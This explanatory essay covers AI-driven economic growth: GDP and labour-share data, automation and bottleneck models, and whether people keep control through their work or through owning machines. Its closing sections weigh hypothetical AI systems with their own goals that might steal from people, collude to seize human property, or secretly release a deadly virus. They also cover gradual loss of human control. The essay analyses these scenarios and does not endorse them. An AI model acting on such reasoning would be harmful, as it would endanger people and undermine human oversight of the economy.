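# Economic growth driven by AI, and whether people would keep control of the economy it creates

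## What growth, coordination and control mean here

AI-driven economic growth is growth in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems do much of the work that people do now, and perhaps much of the investing and trading. It raises the questions of whether this would be the same kind of growth that people coordinate today through firms, markets and governments, and whether people could reliably keep deciding where energy and capital go.

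Answering one question doesn't settle the other. An economy could grow in a completely unfamiliar way while people firmly direct it, or in a familiar way with nobody able to change its course. People could also lose control without AI systems rebelling. An obedient system can carry out a plan that its owner never understood, and people may hand over decisions on purpose because they like the results.

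### What GDP counts

Economic growth means a rise in the total value of the goods and services that an economy produces. The usual measure of that total is gross domestic product (GDP). *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)*, a page in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, defines US GDP as the market value of what labour and property located in the country produce. To avoid double counting, statisticians include flour that a bakery turns into bread only through the price of the bread, but they count the oven separately as investment because it lasts for years. "Real" GDP is the same total with price rises taken out.

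GDP is the sum of consumer spending, private investment, government purchases, and exports minus imports. US real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, or about 1.1% over the three months, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Advisor Perspectives' *An Inside Look at the Q3 2026 GDP Second Estimate* attributes 3.74 percentage points of the annual rate to investment, 2.78 to consumer spending and 0.97 to government, with trade subtracting 3.21. Part of the trade subtraction comes from AI. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, points to surging imports of computer chips and similar goods. When an American company buys a chip from abroad, the purchase is counted as investment and then subtracted as an import, because the chip wasn't made in the US. The investment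 figure alone therefore overstates what the AI building boom added to American production.

GDP is defined without regard to who did the work, who wanted the product or whether it benefited anyone, so a dollar of surgery counts the same as a dollar of data-centre construction.

### Prices, firms and governments

Coordination is the process that determines who produces what, with which resources and for whom. No single office does this for a modern market economy.

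In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge production depends on is scattered among people on the spot, such as a shipper who knows of a half-empty vessel, and that no central planner could collect it in time. He used the example of tin to explain the part that prices play. If a mine fails, or someone finds a profitable new use for the metal, the price rises. Thousands of users who don't know the cause then start to economise on tin or switch to substitutes, whose prices change in turn. The price condenses what all of them need to know into one number. The traders need not be human, since software can read a price and respond to it. Prices also reflect people's wants according to the money behind them, so someone with nothing to spend does not affect the price of tin, however great their need.

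The economist Ronald Coase asked in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) why so much production happens inside companies if prices coordinate so well. Workers usually change departments because a manager tells them to, not because a price has changed. Coase answered that using a market has costs, because buyers must find sellers, discover prices and negotiate contracts. Where giving orders costs less, people form a firm, and the firm grows until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as buying from outside. AI could lower the costs of both using markets and running firms. Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) observe in *The Agentic Economy* that AI systems can take over part of the searching, matching, contracting and monitoring. But monitoring is also a large part of managers' work within firms, so Coase's theory alone does not predict whether firms would grow or shrink.

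Governments also coordinate. They enforce the contracts and property rights that markets and firms rely on. They also tax, redistribute and buy things, and in wartime they may direct a large part of industry.

### Where people come in

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses a cup of coffee to illustrate today's economy. Farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas all help supply it, mostly out of self-interest, and customers can pay for it mainly because they work too.

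People take part in this economy in several roles, and most adults have more than one. Workers supply labour and can withdraw it by quitting or striking. Consumers choose what to buy. Owners provide capital, meaning machines, buildings, chips and software, or financial claims on them. Managers decide whom to hire and what to build, and voters choose the governments that set the rules. Some of this influence is deliberate, as in a vote or a boycott. People also have influence without trying to use it, because firms and states cannot function without their labour and thinking, and Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on this kind.

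Two numbers give a rough idea of people's weight in the economy. Kulveit and colleagues put US consumer spending at around 70% of GDP and the labour share, the fraction of national income paid to people for work, at around 60%. The consumer figure is slightly high but sound. Consumer spending was 67.9% of GDP in 2024, according to FRED's *Shares of gross domestic product*, and 68.2% in September 2025, according to YCharts' *US Personal Consumption Expenditures (I:USPCEGDP)*. In 1967 it was 58.9%.

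Kulveit and colleagues call the labour share remarkably stable for over a century, but the official US series fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). That series covers businesses outside farming, whereas the 60% is a share of the whole GDP, so the gap between them does not mean that labour lost seven points in a year or so. The official series has itself fallen, however, from 66.2% in late 1960 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*) and 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*). Today's AI cannot explain most of that fall, because the share has mostly stayed between 54% and 57% since 2010.

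Consumer spending rose from 66% of GDP in 2000 to 67.9% in 2024, even as the labour share in business fell by several points. Households also spend dividends, pensions, government benefits and borrowed money, which have so far kept consumer spending from falling as a share of GDP. If the labour share fell towards zero, these other sources would have to replace far more income.

### Who benefits, who owns and who decides

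People benefit from growth when they receive some of the goods or income it produces. Ownership is a legal claim to an asset and its returns. Control is the ability to decide how resources are used and to reverse that decision later.

A nurse has retirement savings in a fund that holds shares in a thousand companies. Through the fund, the nurse owns a sliver of each company and can expect a better pension when the companies prosper. But the nurse does not vote at shareholder meetings or decide whether any of them builds a clinic or a data centre. Fund managers and executives do that, often with mostly other people's money. A child at a public school benefits from public spending without owning or deciding anything.

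Arguments about AI go wrong when they confuse growth, coordination and control. US corporate profits rose by $384 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and by a further $206 billion in the third, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The companies' owners, including many pension savers, gained, but this does not mean that those savers had any say in what the companies did or could have stopped it.

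The definition of control includes the ability to reverse decisions because people routinely delegate them. An investor who leaves every trade to a broker still has control if the investor can dismiss the broker and take the money back. The same test applies to an AI agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks and takes actions, including spending money, with limited supervision. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. The principal keeps control if they can find out what the agent did, judge it and undo it. A principal can own the agent and collect everything it earns but still lack control because they can do none of these things.

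### Four respects in which growth could change

How AI-driven growth compares with today's growth depends on what the economy produces, which inputs it needs, who coordinates it and whom it serves.

AI is already changing what the United States produces. Investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the first official estimate, while investment in housing fell by 3.3%. Rainey attributes the fall to data centres displacing home building. Growth in an AI economy would be like today's, only faster, if most of the extra output were homes, medicine and travel, but less like today's if most of it were chips, power stations and robots for making more of the same.

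The possible break with the past is sharper for inputs. Machines have so far needed people to run them, and it takes about two decades to raise and train a worker. With capable enough AI, a company that wanted a thousand more workers could buy chips and electricity instead. Output might then grow much faster than the human population, unless some bottleneck tasks, on which all other output depends, stay slow or scarce.

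Coordination could change even if the economy's institutions still looked familiar. Prices, companies and ministries might all survive while AI systems set the prices, run the companies and draft the regulations.

Roughly two thirds of US output now goes straight to consumers, and the usual justification for investment is that it will provide for people later. Growth would benefit people less if the machines' output went mainly into further expansion that no person had asked for, or towards AI systems' own ends. Growth could also mainly benefit a handful of owners or a state, which would be a familiar kind of injustice on a larger scale.

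An economy can change in one respect and stay the same in another. For example, if robots built houses for families on the orders of an elected government, the economy would have new inputs but still serve the same purpose.

### Two economies that grow 20% a year

Two hypothetical economies have no foreign trade, no government and constant prices. In the starting year, each produces 70 units of consumer goods and 30 of machines. Total output then grows by 20% a year in both. One, the consumer economy, keeps the 70:30 split. In the other, the machine economy, consumer goods grow by only 2% a year and all other growth goes into machines.

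| Year | Total output in each | Consumer economy: consumer goods | Consumer economy: machines | Machine economy: consumer goods | Machine economy: machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 70 | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| 1 | 120 | 84 | 36 | 71 | 49 |
| 5 | 249 | 174 | 75 | 77 | 172 |
| 10 | 619 | 433 | 186 | 85 | 534 |

GDP is identical in every year. By the tenth, consumer goods make up 70% of output in one economy and 14% in the other.

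The breakdown of spending shows a difference between the two economies that the growth rate does not, but it does not show whether anything has gone wrong. People in the machine economy consume 22% more than they did at the start, and they may have chosen to build up a vast stock of machines for their own later use, as a household chooses to save. If they can order the machines to switch to making what people want, and the machines are able to do so, they may end up better off than people in the consumer economy. If nobody can order the switch, the machines will go on making more machines. The growth rate up to that point is the same in both cases.

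Something similar happened in the United States during the Second World War, when the economy grew rapidly while consumers' share of it shrank. Real GDP grew by 17.7% in 1941, 18.9% in 1942 and 17% in 1943, according to DBnomics' *Gross domestic product (line 1)*, a republished official series. Consumer spending fell from 69.3% of GDP in 1940 to 48.4% in 1944, but the difference went to war production, not to machines that build more machines. Consumers' smaller share was still worth about 16% more in 1944 than in 1941, based on applying the spending shares to the totals in FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product (GDPCA)*.

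Then the government cancelled its orders. In 1946 consumer spending recovered to 63.4% of GDP, from 52.6% the year before, and by the same calculation its value rose by more than 6%. Real GDP fell by 11.6%, which makes the year look like a disaster in the growth statistics, but Americans had reversed an enormous diversion of resources, which is what control means here.

### AI agents now, and four views of what comes next

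In the growth figures for 2026, AI appears mostly as something that companies buy. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, links the upward revision of the third-quarter estimate, from 3.4% to 4.3%, to the AI buildout, software investment and consumer spending. It is much harder to find out how many of the underlying decisions AI agents make. Gondauri and Batiashvili assembled public data on AI adoption, investment, industrial robots and electricity use, including $252.3 billion of corporate AI investment in 2024. They conclude that the conditions for an economy of AI agents are visible but the transition is incomplete. Their data do not measure full delegation, since a firm can use AI all day and still leave every purchase to a person. Comparable worldwide figures on the tasks that firms hand to AI do not yet exist.

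There are four competing views of what will happen as agents take on more. Some people expect humans to stay in charge because growth will still need them, if only for the tasks that hold back everything else. Others accept that machines may do all the work but think humans can keep control by owning the machines, since owners can collect the returns and give the orders. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control without anyone seizing it, as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture. They call this process gradual disempowerment. Others would deliberately let AI systems direct the economy because they believe AI would do it better than people can.

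## The case that people stay in charge because growth still needs them

The most reassuring reason to expect people to stay in charge is that the economy will still need their work. Workers have influence over a company that cannot replace them and over a government that their taxes fund. If some work remains that only people can do, they will keep much of that influence without having to fight for it.

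### Slow adoption and the choice of what to delegate

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this case in a 2025 essay, "AI as Normal Technology", and restated it later that year in a guide for their newsletter of the same name. By "normal" they mean that AI will change society through the same long series of steps as earlier technologies, including major ones like electricity. A laboratory improves a model, a company builds a product around it, users learn to work with the product, and organisations and laws adapt. A more capable model does little to speed up the later steps. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it.

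On this account, AI does good or harm only when someone deploys it, and every deployment gives people a chance to set limits. Narayanan and Kapoor apply this even to AI that improves itself. Improving its own design would not give an AI system, for instance, the legal right to sign contracts or a hospital's permission to treat patients. They say many limits on AI's power are, and should be, outside the AI systems themselves. Their view is therefore partly a recommendation, which people could fail to follow.

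Narayanan and Kapoor test the argument on software engineering in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026). AI has advanced further there than in other professions, firms have adopted it exceptionally fast, and few regulations stand in the way. Even so, they find enough evidence to reject the idea that mass layoffs follow once AI reaches some threshold of ability. They compare knowledge work to a sandwich whose layers are deciding what to do, doing it and delivering the result. AI compresses the middle layer, but someone must still work out what the customer needs, fit the finished program into the customer's business and answer for it if it fails. They argue that greater capability alone will not remove the outer layers, so human work shifts towards directing AI.

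The software evidence is strong evidence against the claim that layoffs are automatic, but weaker support for the "won't" in the essay's title. Engineers kept the work of deciding and delivering while AI was mainly good at writing code. That does not show who would do this work once AI could also interview customers and choose features. Firms decide what to delegate, but they compete with each other, and a firm that keeps people in a slow step may lose business to one that does not. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to predict what comes after the more advanced AI they describe.

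One version of the argument could hold even if machines did everything better than people. The economist Patrick Francois (2019), in *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth"*, argues that managing the machines would become the main human job. For example, people might programme machines in 2035 to maximise human welfare, but care much more about animals by 2050. The machines could not settle whether society still wanted the old goal. People would have to find out what the machines were doing, explain it to other citizens, agree on new aims and redirect the machines. Francois expects this to take immense effort, especially in societies that give everyone a say.

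But the factories would keep running, and the economy would keep growing, if nobody did this work. People would need to do it to stay in charge. Francois gives a good reason for them to keep managing machines, but identifies no economic force that would make the machines' owners let them.

### Two routes to a labour share of zero

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), written for the newsletter Economic Forces, the economist Brian Albrecht responds to a prediction by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that pay could shrink to almost nothing as a share of income. Albrecht thinks a fall in the labour share from 60% to 30% is plausible, but that a fall to zero needs one of two extreme conditions. He says Séb Krier, who works on AI policy, reaches much the same conclusion.

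One condition is that machines become perfect substitutes for people, with no task left in which people have even a relative advantage. The other is that capital grows without limit, so that income from capital dwarfs wages even if workers still earn something. That requires investors to keep finding it worthwhile to add more capital. Albrecht supposes that savers want a return of 3–5% a year after subtracting the value their machines lose. Rapid progress in AI makes that return harder to earn because it makes last year's chips obsolete. If a chip earns 20% of its price in a year but loses 18% of its value to newer models, the owner is left with 2% and may stop buying chips. Capital's share of income might then rise to 60% or 70% and stay there.

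Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, give a reason to think perfect substitution of machines for workers is more plausible than it sounds. Suppose someone can build a robot that does everything a worker does, but at a high price. Firms ignore it while wages are low. As the economy grows, wages rise until the robot costs less than the worker, and firms can then swap one for the other. The argument therefore doesn't require people and machines to be interchangeable from the start, because rising wages eventually make them so.

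Perfect substitution would not necessarily make labour worthless, although Albrecht says it would. In the simplest version of Trammell and Korinek's model, a worker keeps producing and earning the same amount while machines multiply. The labour share falls towards zero because capital grows. Both of Albrecht's routes therefore depend on whether owners can keep adding machines profitably, which depends partly on energy, land and materials.

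The labour share is also an imperfect guide to workers' power. A few people whose work is essential to production could stop the economy even if they earned only a small part of its income. A much larger group with a bigger share could have no such leverage if machines were available to replace them.

### How growth speeds up as machines take over tasks

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, start from a simple model by the economist Joseph Zeira. People do each task until someone automates it, and capital does it from then on. Output is

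Y = A Kᵅ L¹⁻ᵅ

where Y is output, A the level of technology, K capital and L labour. The exponent α measures how large a part of production machines have taken over, and it also equals capital's share of income.

If technology improves by g a year, it directly raises output per person by g a year. People invest a constant fraction of output, so in the long run capital per person grows as fast as output per person and contributes α times that growth. Growth in output per person therefore equals g plus α times itself, which works out as g/(1 − α). If g is 1%, output per person grows by 1.5% a year when α is one third and by 10% when α is 0.9. A higher α gives faster growth because machines help to produce more machines, and a fixed supply of people limits this process less when machines do more of the work.

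At α = 1 the formula divides by zero, so it no longer applies. Output no longer depends on labour and becomes Y = AK, so each extra machine adds as much as the one before. Capital then grows at a rate of sA − δ a year, where s is the fraction of output that people invest and δ is the fraction of capital that wears out each year.

Suppose that three units of capital produce one unit of output a year, people invest 25% of output, and 5% of capital wears out each year. The economy grows by 3.3% a year without any technological progress. If capital becomes twice as productive, growth rises to 11.7%. If capital keeps becoming more productive, growth keeps accelerating, as in Trammell and Korinek's example of robots that double in number one year and triple the next. Under full automation, the supply of people no longer limits growth, but the speed of growth still depends on how fast machines can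 reproduce.

Zeira's model does not fit the past well. It predicts that automation raises the growth rate and capital's share of income, but both stayed roughly constant in the United States for most of the twentieth century, even though firms have been automating since the Industrial Revolution. Aghion and colleagues therefore change the model so that tasks depend on each other more strongly, which creates bottlenecks.

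### Bottleneck tasks

The strength of a bottleneck depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily producers replace one thing with another when relative prices change. An elasticity of 0.5 means that if coding becomes 10% cheaper relative to other work, firms shift their mix towards coding by only about 5%.

Suppose a small economy needs two equally weighted tasks, writing code and deciding what to build, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them. If X₁ is the amount of code and X₂ the amount of deciding, output is 2 ÷ (1/X₁ + 1/X₂). AI takes over the coding and does more and more of it, while 100 people keep deciding what to build.

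| Code | Deciding | Output | Income of the people who decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 200 | 100 | 133 | 89 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 182 | 165 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 200 | 200 |

Even unlimited code only doubles output, but it quadruples the deciders' income, because code becomes so cheap that almost everything customers pay goes to the people doing the scarce task. If another 100 people who used to write code could learn to decide equally well, output would reach 400. The bottleneck argument is strongest here, because automation makes people both richer and harder to do without.

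How much automation raises output depends on how much of production it covers. With the same elasticity, an unlimited supply of tasks that make up 2% of costs raises output by about 2%, while an unlimited supply of tasks that make up 90% raises it tenfold. A tenfold rise would transform the economy, but people would still do the tasks that made up the other 10% of costs, and could hold back everything else.

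In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Machines end up doing almost everything, yet growth stays steady and workers still receive about two thirds of income. Automated goods keep getting cheaper, so people spend a larger part of their money on the few things that still need human work. But if firms automate fast enough relative to how much they invest, capital's share of income goes to 100%, a result the economist Pascual Restrepo worked out for Aghion and colleagues.

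Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks weak links and use US data to estimate how much they will slow AI's effects. In the private business sector, machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs since 1950. Had firms stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87% of the later growth in total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labour and capital do not explain, would not have happened. Improving machines only at the tasks they already did would have added little. Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks firms had automated in each year, a step they call heroic.

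They then simulate the future with a model in which automation produces new ideas and new ideas lead to more automation. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth eventually explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, illustrates the idea with computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert. But AI could also learn to decide what to compute, and the prediction of slow growth depends on how long such tasks still need people. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to this issue. Economists treat bottlenecks as serious constraints, while many AI researchers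 expect AI to have large effects within decades or even years.

### What happens when the last tasks go

Bottlenecks protect people only until every task can be automated. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, concludes that it is hard to construct a scenario in which full automation is possible but explosive growth never comes, because automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks. Growth could still be moderate for a long time if some tasks took vastly more computing power to automate than others.

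Wages can collapse before every task is automated. As Trammell and Korinek explain, Korinek and Suh show that the outcome depends on how fast automation advances relative to investment. Suppose there are 100 equally important tasks, 100 workers and 300 machines, each of which can do as much as one worker at any automated task. If machines can do 50 of the tasks, each automated task gets six machines and each human task gets two workers. Workers are scarce and earn more than machines. If machines can do 75 tasks, each automated task gets four machines and each human task gets four workers. If machines can do 90, the remaining ten tasks would have ten workers each, so some workers would be better off doing automated tasks, where they can earn only what a machine earns.

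With 900 machines, workers would keep their advantage until machines could do 90 of the 100 tasks. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes a race between investment, which raises wages, and automation, which lowers them as it speeds up. Once machines can do all 100 tasks, no amount of investment restores the workers' advantage.

Korinek and Suh (2024) simulate several such races in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do all human work. In their baseline AGI scenario, automation is complete after 20 years. Wages rise slightly, collapse before automation is complete, and then equal the return on capital. The economy settles at growth of 18% a year. If full automation takes only five years, wages collapse after about three. In another scenario, AI automates many tasks in a burst but leaves a long tail of difficult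 ones. Wages collapse at first, then recover as investment catches up.

According to Trammell and Korinek, the early rise in wages is a robust result, but how far wages later fall depends on the assumptions used. Assumptions that fit past data equally well can imply quite different wages after full automation.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't Be Missed*, asks where the economy ends up once AI can do every kind of work and computing power grows without limit. Growth requires more bottleneck work, such as producing energy, advancing science or making decisions, but can continue without more accessory work, such as crafts or fine dining. In this economy, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, and people may keep some of the accessory work because it is not worth spending computing power on.

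Today, scarce workers share in growth because other production depends on them. In Restrepo's economy, the value of the computing power that a worker saves then sets the wage. If an hour of a lawyer's work would take computing power that could earn $3 elsewhere, the lawyer earns at most $3 an hour, however rich the economy becomes. Output grows as fast as computing power, and the labour share tends to zero. The labour share is at most half when machines have as much effective computing power as all workers together, and at most 10% when they have nine times as much.

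People still work in this economy, but output would hardly fall if half of them stopped, so their jobs would give them almost no bargaining power. Restrepo's result requires only that machines become able to do the work and that people keep building computers. It does not require violence, disobedience or a sudden takeover by AI.

### Trading with workers that can be copied

Comparative advantage is a common answer to fears of full automation. Two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, as the economist David Ricardo showed for countries. Suppose an AI worker can write 100 reports or cook 20 meals in an hour, and a person can write one report or cook two meals. The AI worker gives up five reports for each meal it cooks, but the person gives up only half a report, so the person should cook. If AI workers are few and all busy writing, the person can sell each meal for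 almost five reports and earn nearly ten reports an hour, instead of the one they could write.

Suppose instead that anyone can run another copy of the AI worker for $1 an hour. No meal can sell for more than five cents, because at any higher price someone would start another copy to cook. The person earns ten cents an hour from cooking and one cent from writing. Comparative advantage still holds, since cooking pays ten times as much as writing. But the price of a meal now depends on what it costs to run another AI worker, not on what the AI worker would otherwise have written.

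Restrepo points out that Ricardo's principle does not require both sides to specialise. When a large country trades with a small one, the large country may produce both goods and set their prices, and AI would be in the large country's position.

A wage of ten cents might be no hardship if all prices were so low that it bought two meals. Restrepo uses a version of this point to argue that total wages could not end up lower than before AGI, because people could always set aside a zone without AI and carry on as before. Restrepo adds that the argument fails if AI uses some limited resource that workers also need. For example, if data centres bid up the rent on a small plot for a home to $5 a day, a cook who earns $1 in ten hours cannot afford to live there.

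Equipment poses a similar problem. The people in an AI-free zone would need tractors, ovens and offices, but the owners of these might earn more by investing in AI. In one of the models that Trammell and Korinek review, better robots draw capital away from the equipment that people use. Wages then rise only if the productivity of human work grows fast enough to make up for the loss. When production also needs a fixed amount of land, more productive machines can lower wages even as total output grows.

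People might still pay extra for human work. Trammell and Korinek give childcare, sport, the arts and religious services as examples, and note that spending on horses never approached zero after cars replaced them. Such demand could support many jobs, but economic theory cannot predict how well they would pay. This demand also depends on customers having money, which after full automation would have to come mainly from owning capital or from being given a share of its returns.

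### What it would cost to keep AI as a tool

People could also stay necessary if governments or firms chose to let AI only assist them. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, estimates how much growth might be lost through that choice. In its "Tool World" scenario, AI makes human researchers more productive but never replaces a worker. In "Agent World", AI agents work and do research on their own, and more computing power means more agents. Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045, varying uncertain quantities such as how many people's production work one AI agent could do (one to ten) and the share of GDP spent on computing hardware (0.3% to 10%).

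| Scenario | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth | Mean GDP in 2045, relative to no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World's GDP in 2045 is 3.55 times Tool World's, but a small number of runs with runaway growth pull that average up. If each world grew at its median rate for 20 years, Agent World would end up only about 65% richer. Tool World grows faster in about 2% of runs. The results depend most on how many agents a given amount of computing power can support and how much the economy invests in computing power.

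The simulations cannot show whether bottlenecks will last, because Sytsma assumes the answer in each scenario. The human population limits growth in Tool World, while agents in Agent World substitute perfectly for workers. Sytsma also assumes that the agents are safe and that the economy adopts them smoothly, and does not estimate what happens to people's wages.

The numbers are more useful as a measure of how tempting it would be to leave Tool World. Sytsma estimates that staying there until 2045 would have to bring other benefits, such as safety or stability, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP to make up for the lost growth. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations can decide what to delegate, but many would have strong reasons to delegate more if the lost growth were anywhere near this large.

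### Pay, jobs and output in 2025 and 2026

The US labour share, which is hourly pay divided by the value of what an hour of work produces, has fallen by about 17% since early 2000, according to official figures. Pay itself may have risen over that time, but by less than productivity. Restrepo's model predicts a falling labour share, but most of this fall came before AI could do much office work.

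Growth figures are unlikely to show soon which kind of model is right. Jones and Tonetti report forecasts that AI will raise annual productivity growth over the next decade by anywhere from less than 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points. Even the higher figure would be hard to distinguish from ordinary swings in a year or two of data.

The jobs evidence fits the bottleneck view best. As of June 2026, the mass layoffs that some had predicted in software engineering had not happened, even though few other professions have taken up AI so quickly. Past data also support this view, since most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour are below one, as Albrecht notes. But those estimates are based on machines that needed people to run them, and may be a poor guide to machines that do not.

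For now, the bottleneck models describe the economy better than the models of full automation. But both kinds of model make similar predictions for the early years. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages also rise before they collapse, and in Restrepo's, the limits on pay apply only once computing power is abundant.

Computing power is still scarce by that standard. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain. That number has doubled about every ten months for six years. At that rate, it would pass eight billion, roughly one for every living person, in about eight more years. The fact that people still have jobs at ordinary wages in 2026 is therefore not evidence against Restrepo's model.

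Pay in heavily automated occupations would be a better test. If bottlenecks persist, people who do the remaining tasks should earn more as AI makes the rest of the job cheaper, as in the example of code and decisions. If AI can do the whole job, pay should fall towards the cost of running the AI and then follow that cost down. Average pay may not show which is happening. Restrepo shows that if computing power is plentiful and AI learns one skill at a time, workers whose skills AI learns last can earn unusually high wages until it learns those too.

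Economists would also need to know which tasks firms hand over, especially deciding and delivering, and whether firms that add computing power without adding staff can keep expanding. In the past, new occupations partly made up for the jobs that machines took, but Trammell and Korinek argue that this cannot continue once machines match all the abilities that people bring to work. An especially useful sign of that change would be firms creating new jobs and giving them to AI from the start.

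## The case that people stay in charge because they own the machines

If machines can do every task, the economy may no longer need people's work, but people may still own it. In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income shrinks to almost nothing, and nearly all income goes to whoever owns the computing power. On the ownership view, AI systems and robots are capital like any other, and their owners are people. A landlord can collect rent and choose tenants without having built the house, and people could likewise earn income from a fully automated economy and control it without doing the work.

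The argument has four premises. Courts will enforce owners' claims to their property. Firms compete to serve whoever has money, and people have the money. Obedient AI lets owners do more with what they have. Finally, AI systems with their own aims may gain more by trading under the law than by seizing people's property.

Growth would then work as it does now, but with machines in place of workers. Producers would still respond to prices, and investors would put money where they expected a return. Trammell and Patel (2025) point out in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that this does not require private owners. If a government owned all the capital, AI entrepreneurs could still compete and try out new products, while people received cash and decided what to consume.

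### Living on assets instead of wages

The economist Robin Hanson expects machines to become cheap, nearly perfect substitutes for workers, which would push wages down to subsistence for people and machines alike. The economist Bryan Caplan, restating Hanson's view for Econlib, writes that people would still live well because they would own land, capital and vast numbers of robots, while the machines earned only enough to keep running.

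In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson compares living among robots far more capable than people to retiring abroad. Retirees choosing a country want low prices and safety from theft, and hardly need its residents to share their values. Hanson argues that the same goes for people living among robots. If the robots settle their own disputes by the law that also protects people's property, people's "retirement income" should buy a place that is "comfortable if not central". People would have comfort more than control, since they would mostly watch what the robots do.

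Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) are more optimistic in *Life after work*. They write for Mechanize, which wants full automation as soon as possible and sells training environments to leading AI labs (Filan, 2026, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*). They expect wages to collapse but most people to become vastly better off, because even a small holding of capital would pay for a comfortable retirement. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Matthew Barnett put the chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years at about one in three.

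Barnett and colleagues compare humanity's future to life in Qatar, where migrants make up roughly 94% of the workforce but citizens receive most of the welfare benefits, including minimum pensions of over $5,700 a month. The example shows that a small group can live well on the work of a much larger one. But Qataris receive these pensions as citizens, not as shareholders, so the comparison supports relying on a government at least as much as it supports relying on property.

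### What money could buy

Money does not reliably buy talent today. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, started two years before SpaceX and had more funding for most of its history, yet SpaceX overtook it. Rich people often cannot tell who the best engineers are, and the best engineers may have plans of their own.

Capital would matter more if AI could do all the work. Anyone who could pay for the computing power could run a thousand copies of the best engineering AI available, and obedient copies would have no ambitions that competed with the owner's. The owner could turn money into results without persuading anyone to help.

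The same change would close off the main way people without capital become rich. Today, new founders take business from established companies and keep part of the gains. Trammell and Patel write that this source of turnover disappears once the entrepreneurs are themselves capital, which owners can buy and leave to their children.

### Why AI systems might respect people's property

AI systems that do not share people's aims might still have reasons not to rob people. In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), Barnett imagines an AI system that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. If it is about as capable as a human, theft and violence are bad strategies, because the authorities may switch it off and so stop it making paperclips. If the law lets it own property and trade, it can earn money and buy paperclips openly. Barnett draws on the political scientist James Fearon, who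 argued in 1995 that rational opponents go to war because bargaining fails, not merely because they want different things.

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein make a similar argument in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). If AI systems can make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, they can make many small trades with people, and the value of future trades gives both sides a reason to keep the peace. But Guive Assadi, Mechanize's chief of staff, observes that this assumes AI systems will want to buy human labour. Under full automation, they would have little reason to buy it.

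In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi tries to avoid that assumption. Private and state property in Alaska is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and could easily win a war over it. Assadi thinks they don't mainly because every other owner would fear being next, and people would stop working and investing. AI systems that owned property would have the same reason not to rob people, even people who contributed nothing.

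Assadi concedes that this reasoning fails if one AI system quickly outgrows everyone else, or if AI systems coordinate well enough to rob people and still trust each other. In January 2026, Assadi put the chance of AI software rapidly improving itself without more chips at 5–10%, partly because past progress had also depended on more computing power and data.

Another objection, from a reader of Barnett's post, is that an AI system might profit from secretly releasing a deadly virus, since it could not fall ill itself, and a 40% chance of getting caught might not deter it. AI systems could also gain as a group by agreeing to take everything people own. A bargain to avoid this would amount to extortion, and people would have less to offer each year. Barnett replied that societies make such strategies unprofitable by punishing them. This is convincing for AI systems that the authorities can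 catch, which is why Barnett's example assumes roughly human abilities, but much less convincing for systems that can outwit the police.

People might not need AI systems to value them. Patel's *Give AIs a stake in the future* compares people to pensioners. An American with a six-figure salary hands over roughly 20% of it to old people, mostly strangers, because paying is easier than breaking the law or emigrating. AI systems might support people for the same reason if the burden were tolerable. But pensioners also vote, so their income does not depend only on taxpayers finding it easier to pay.

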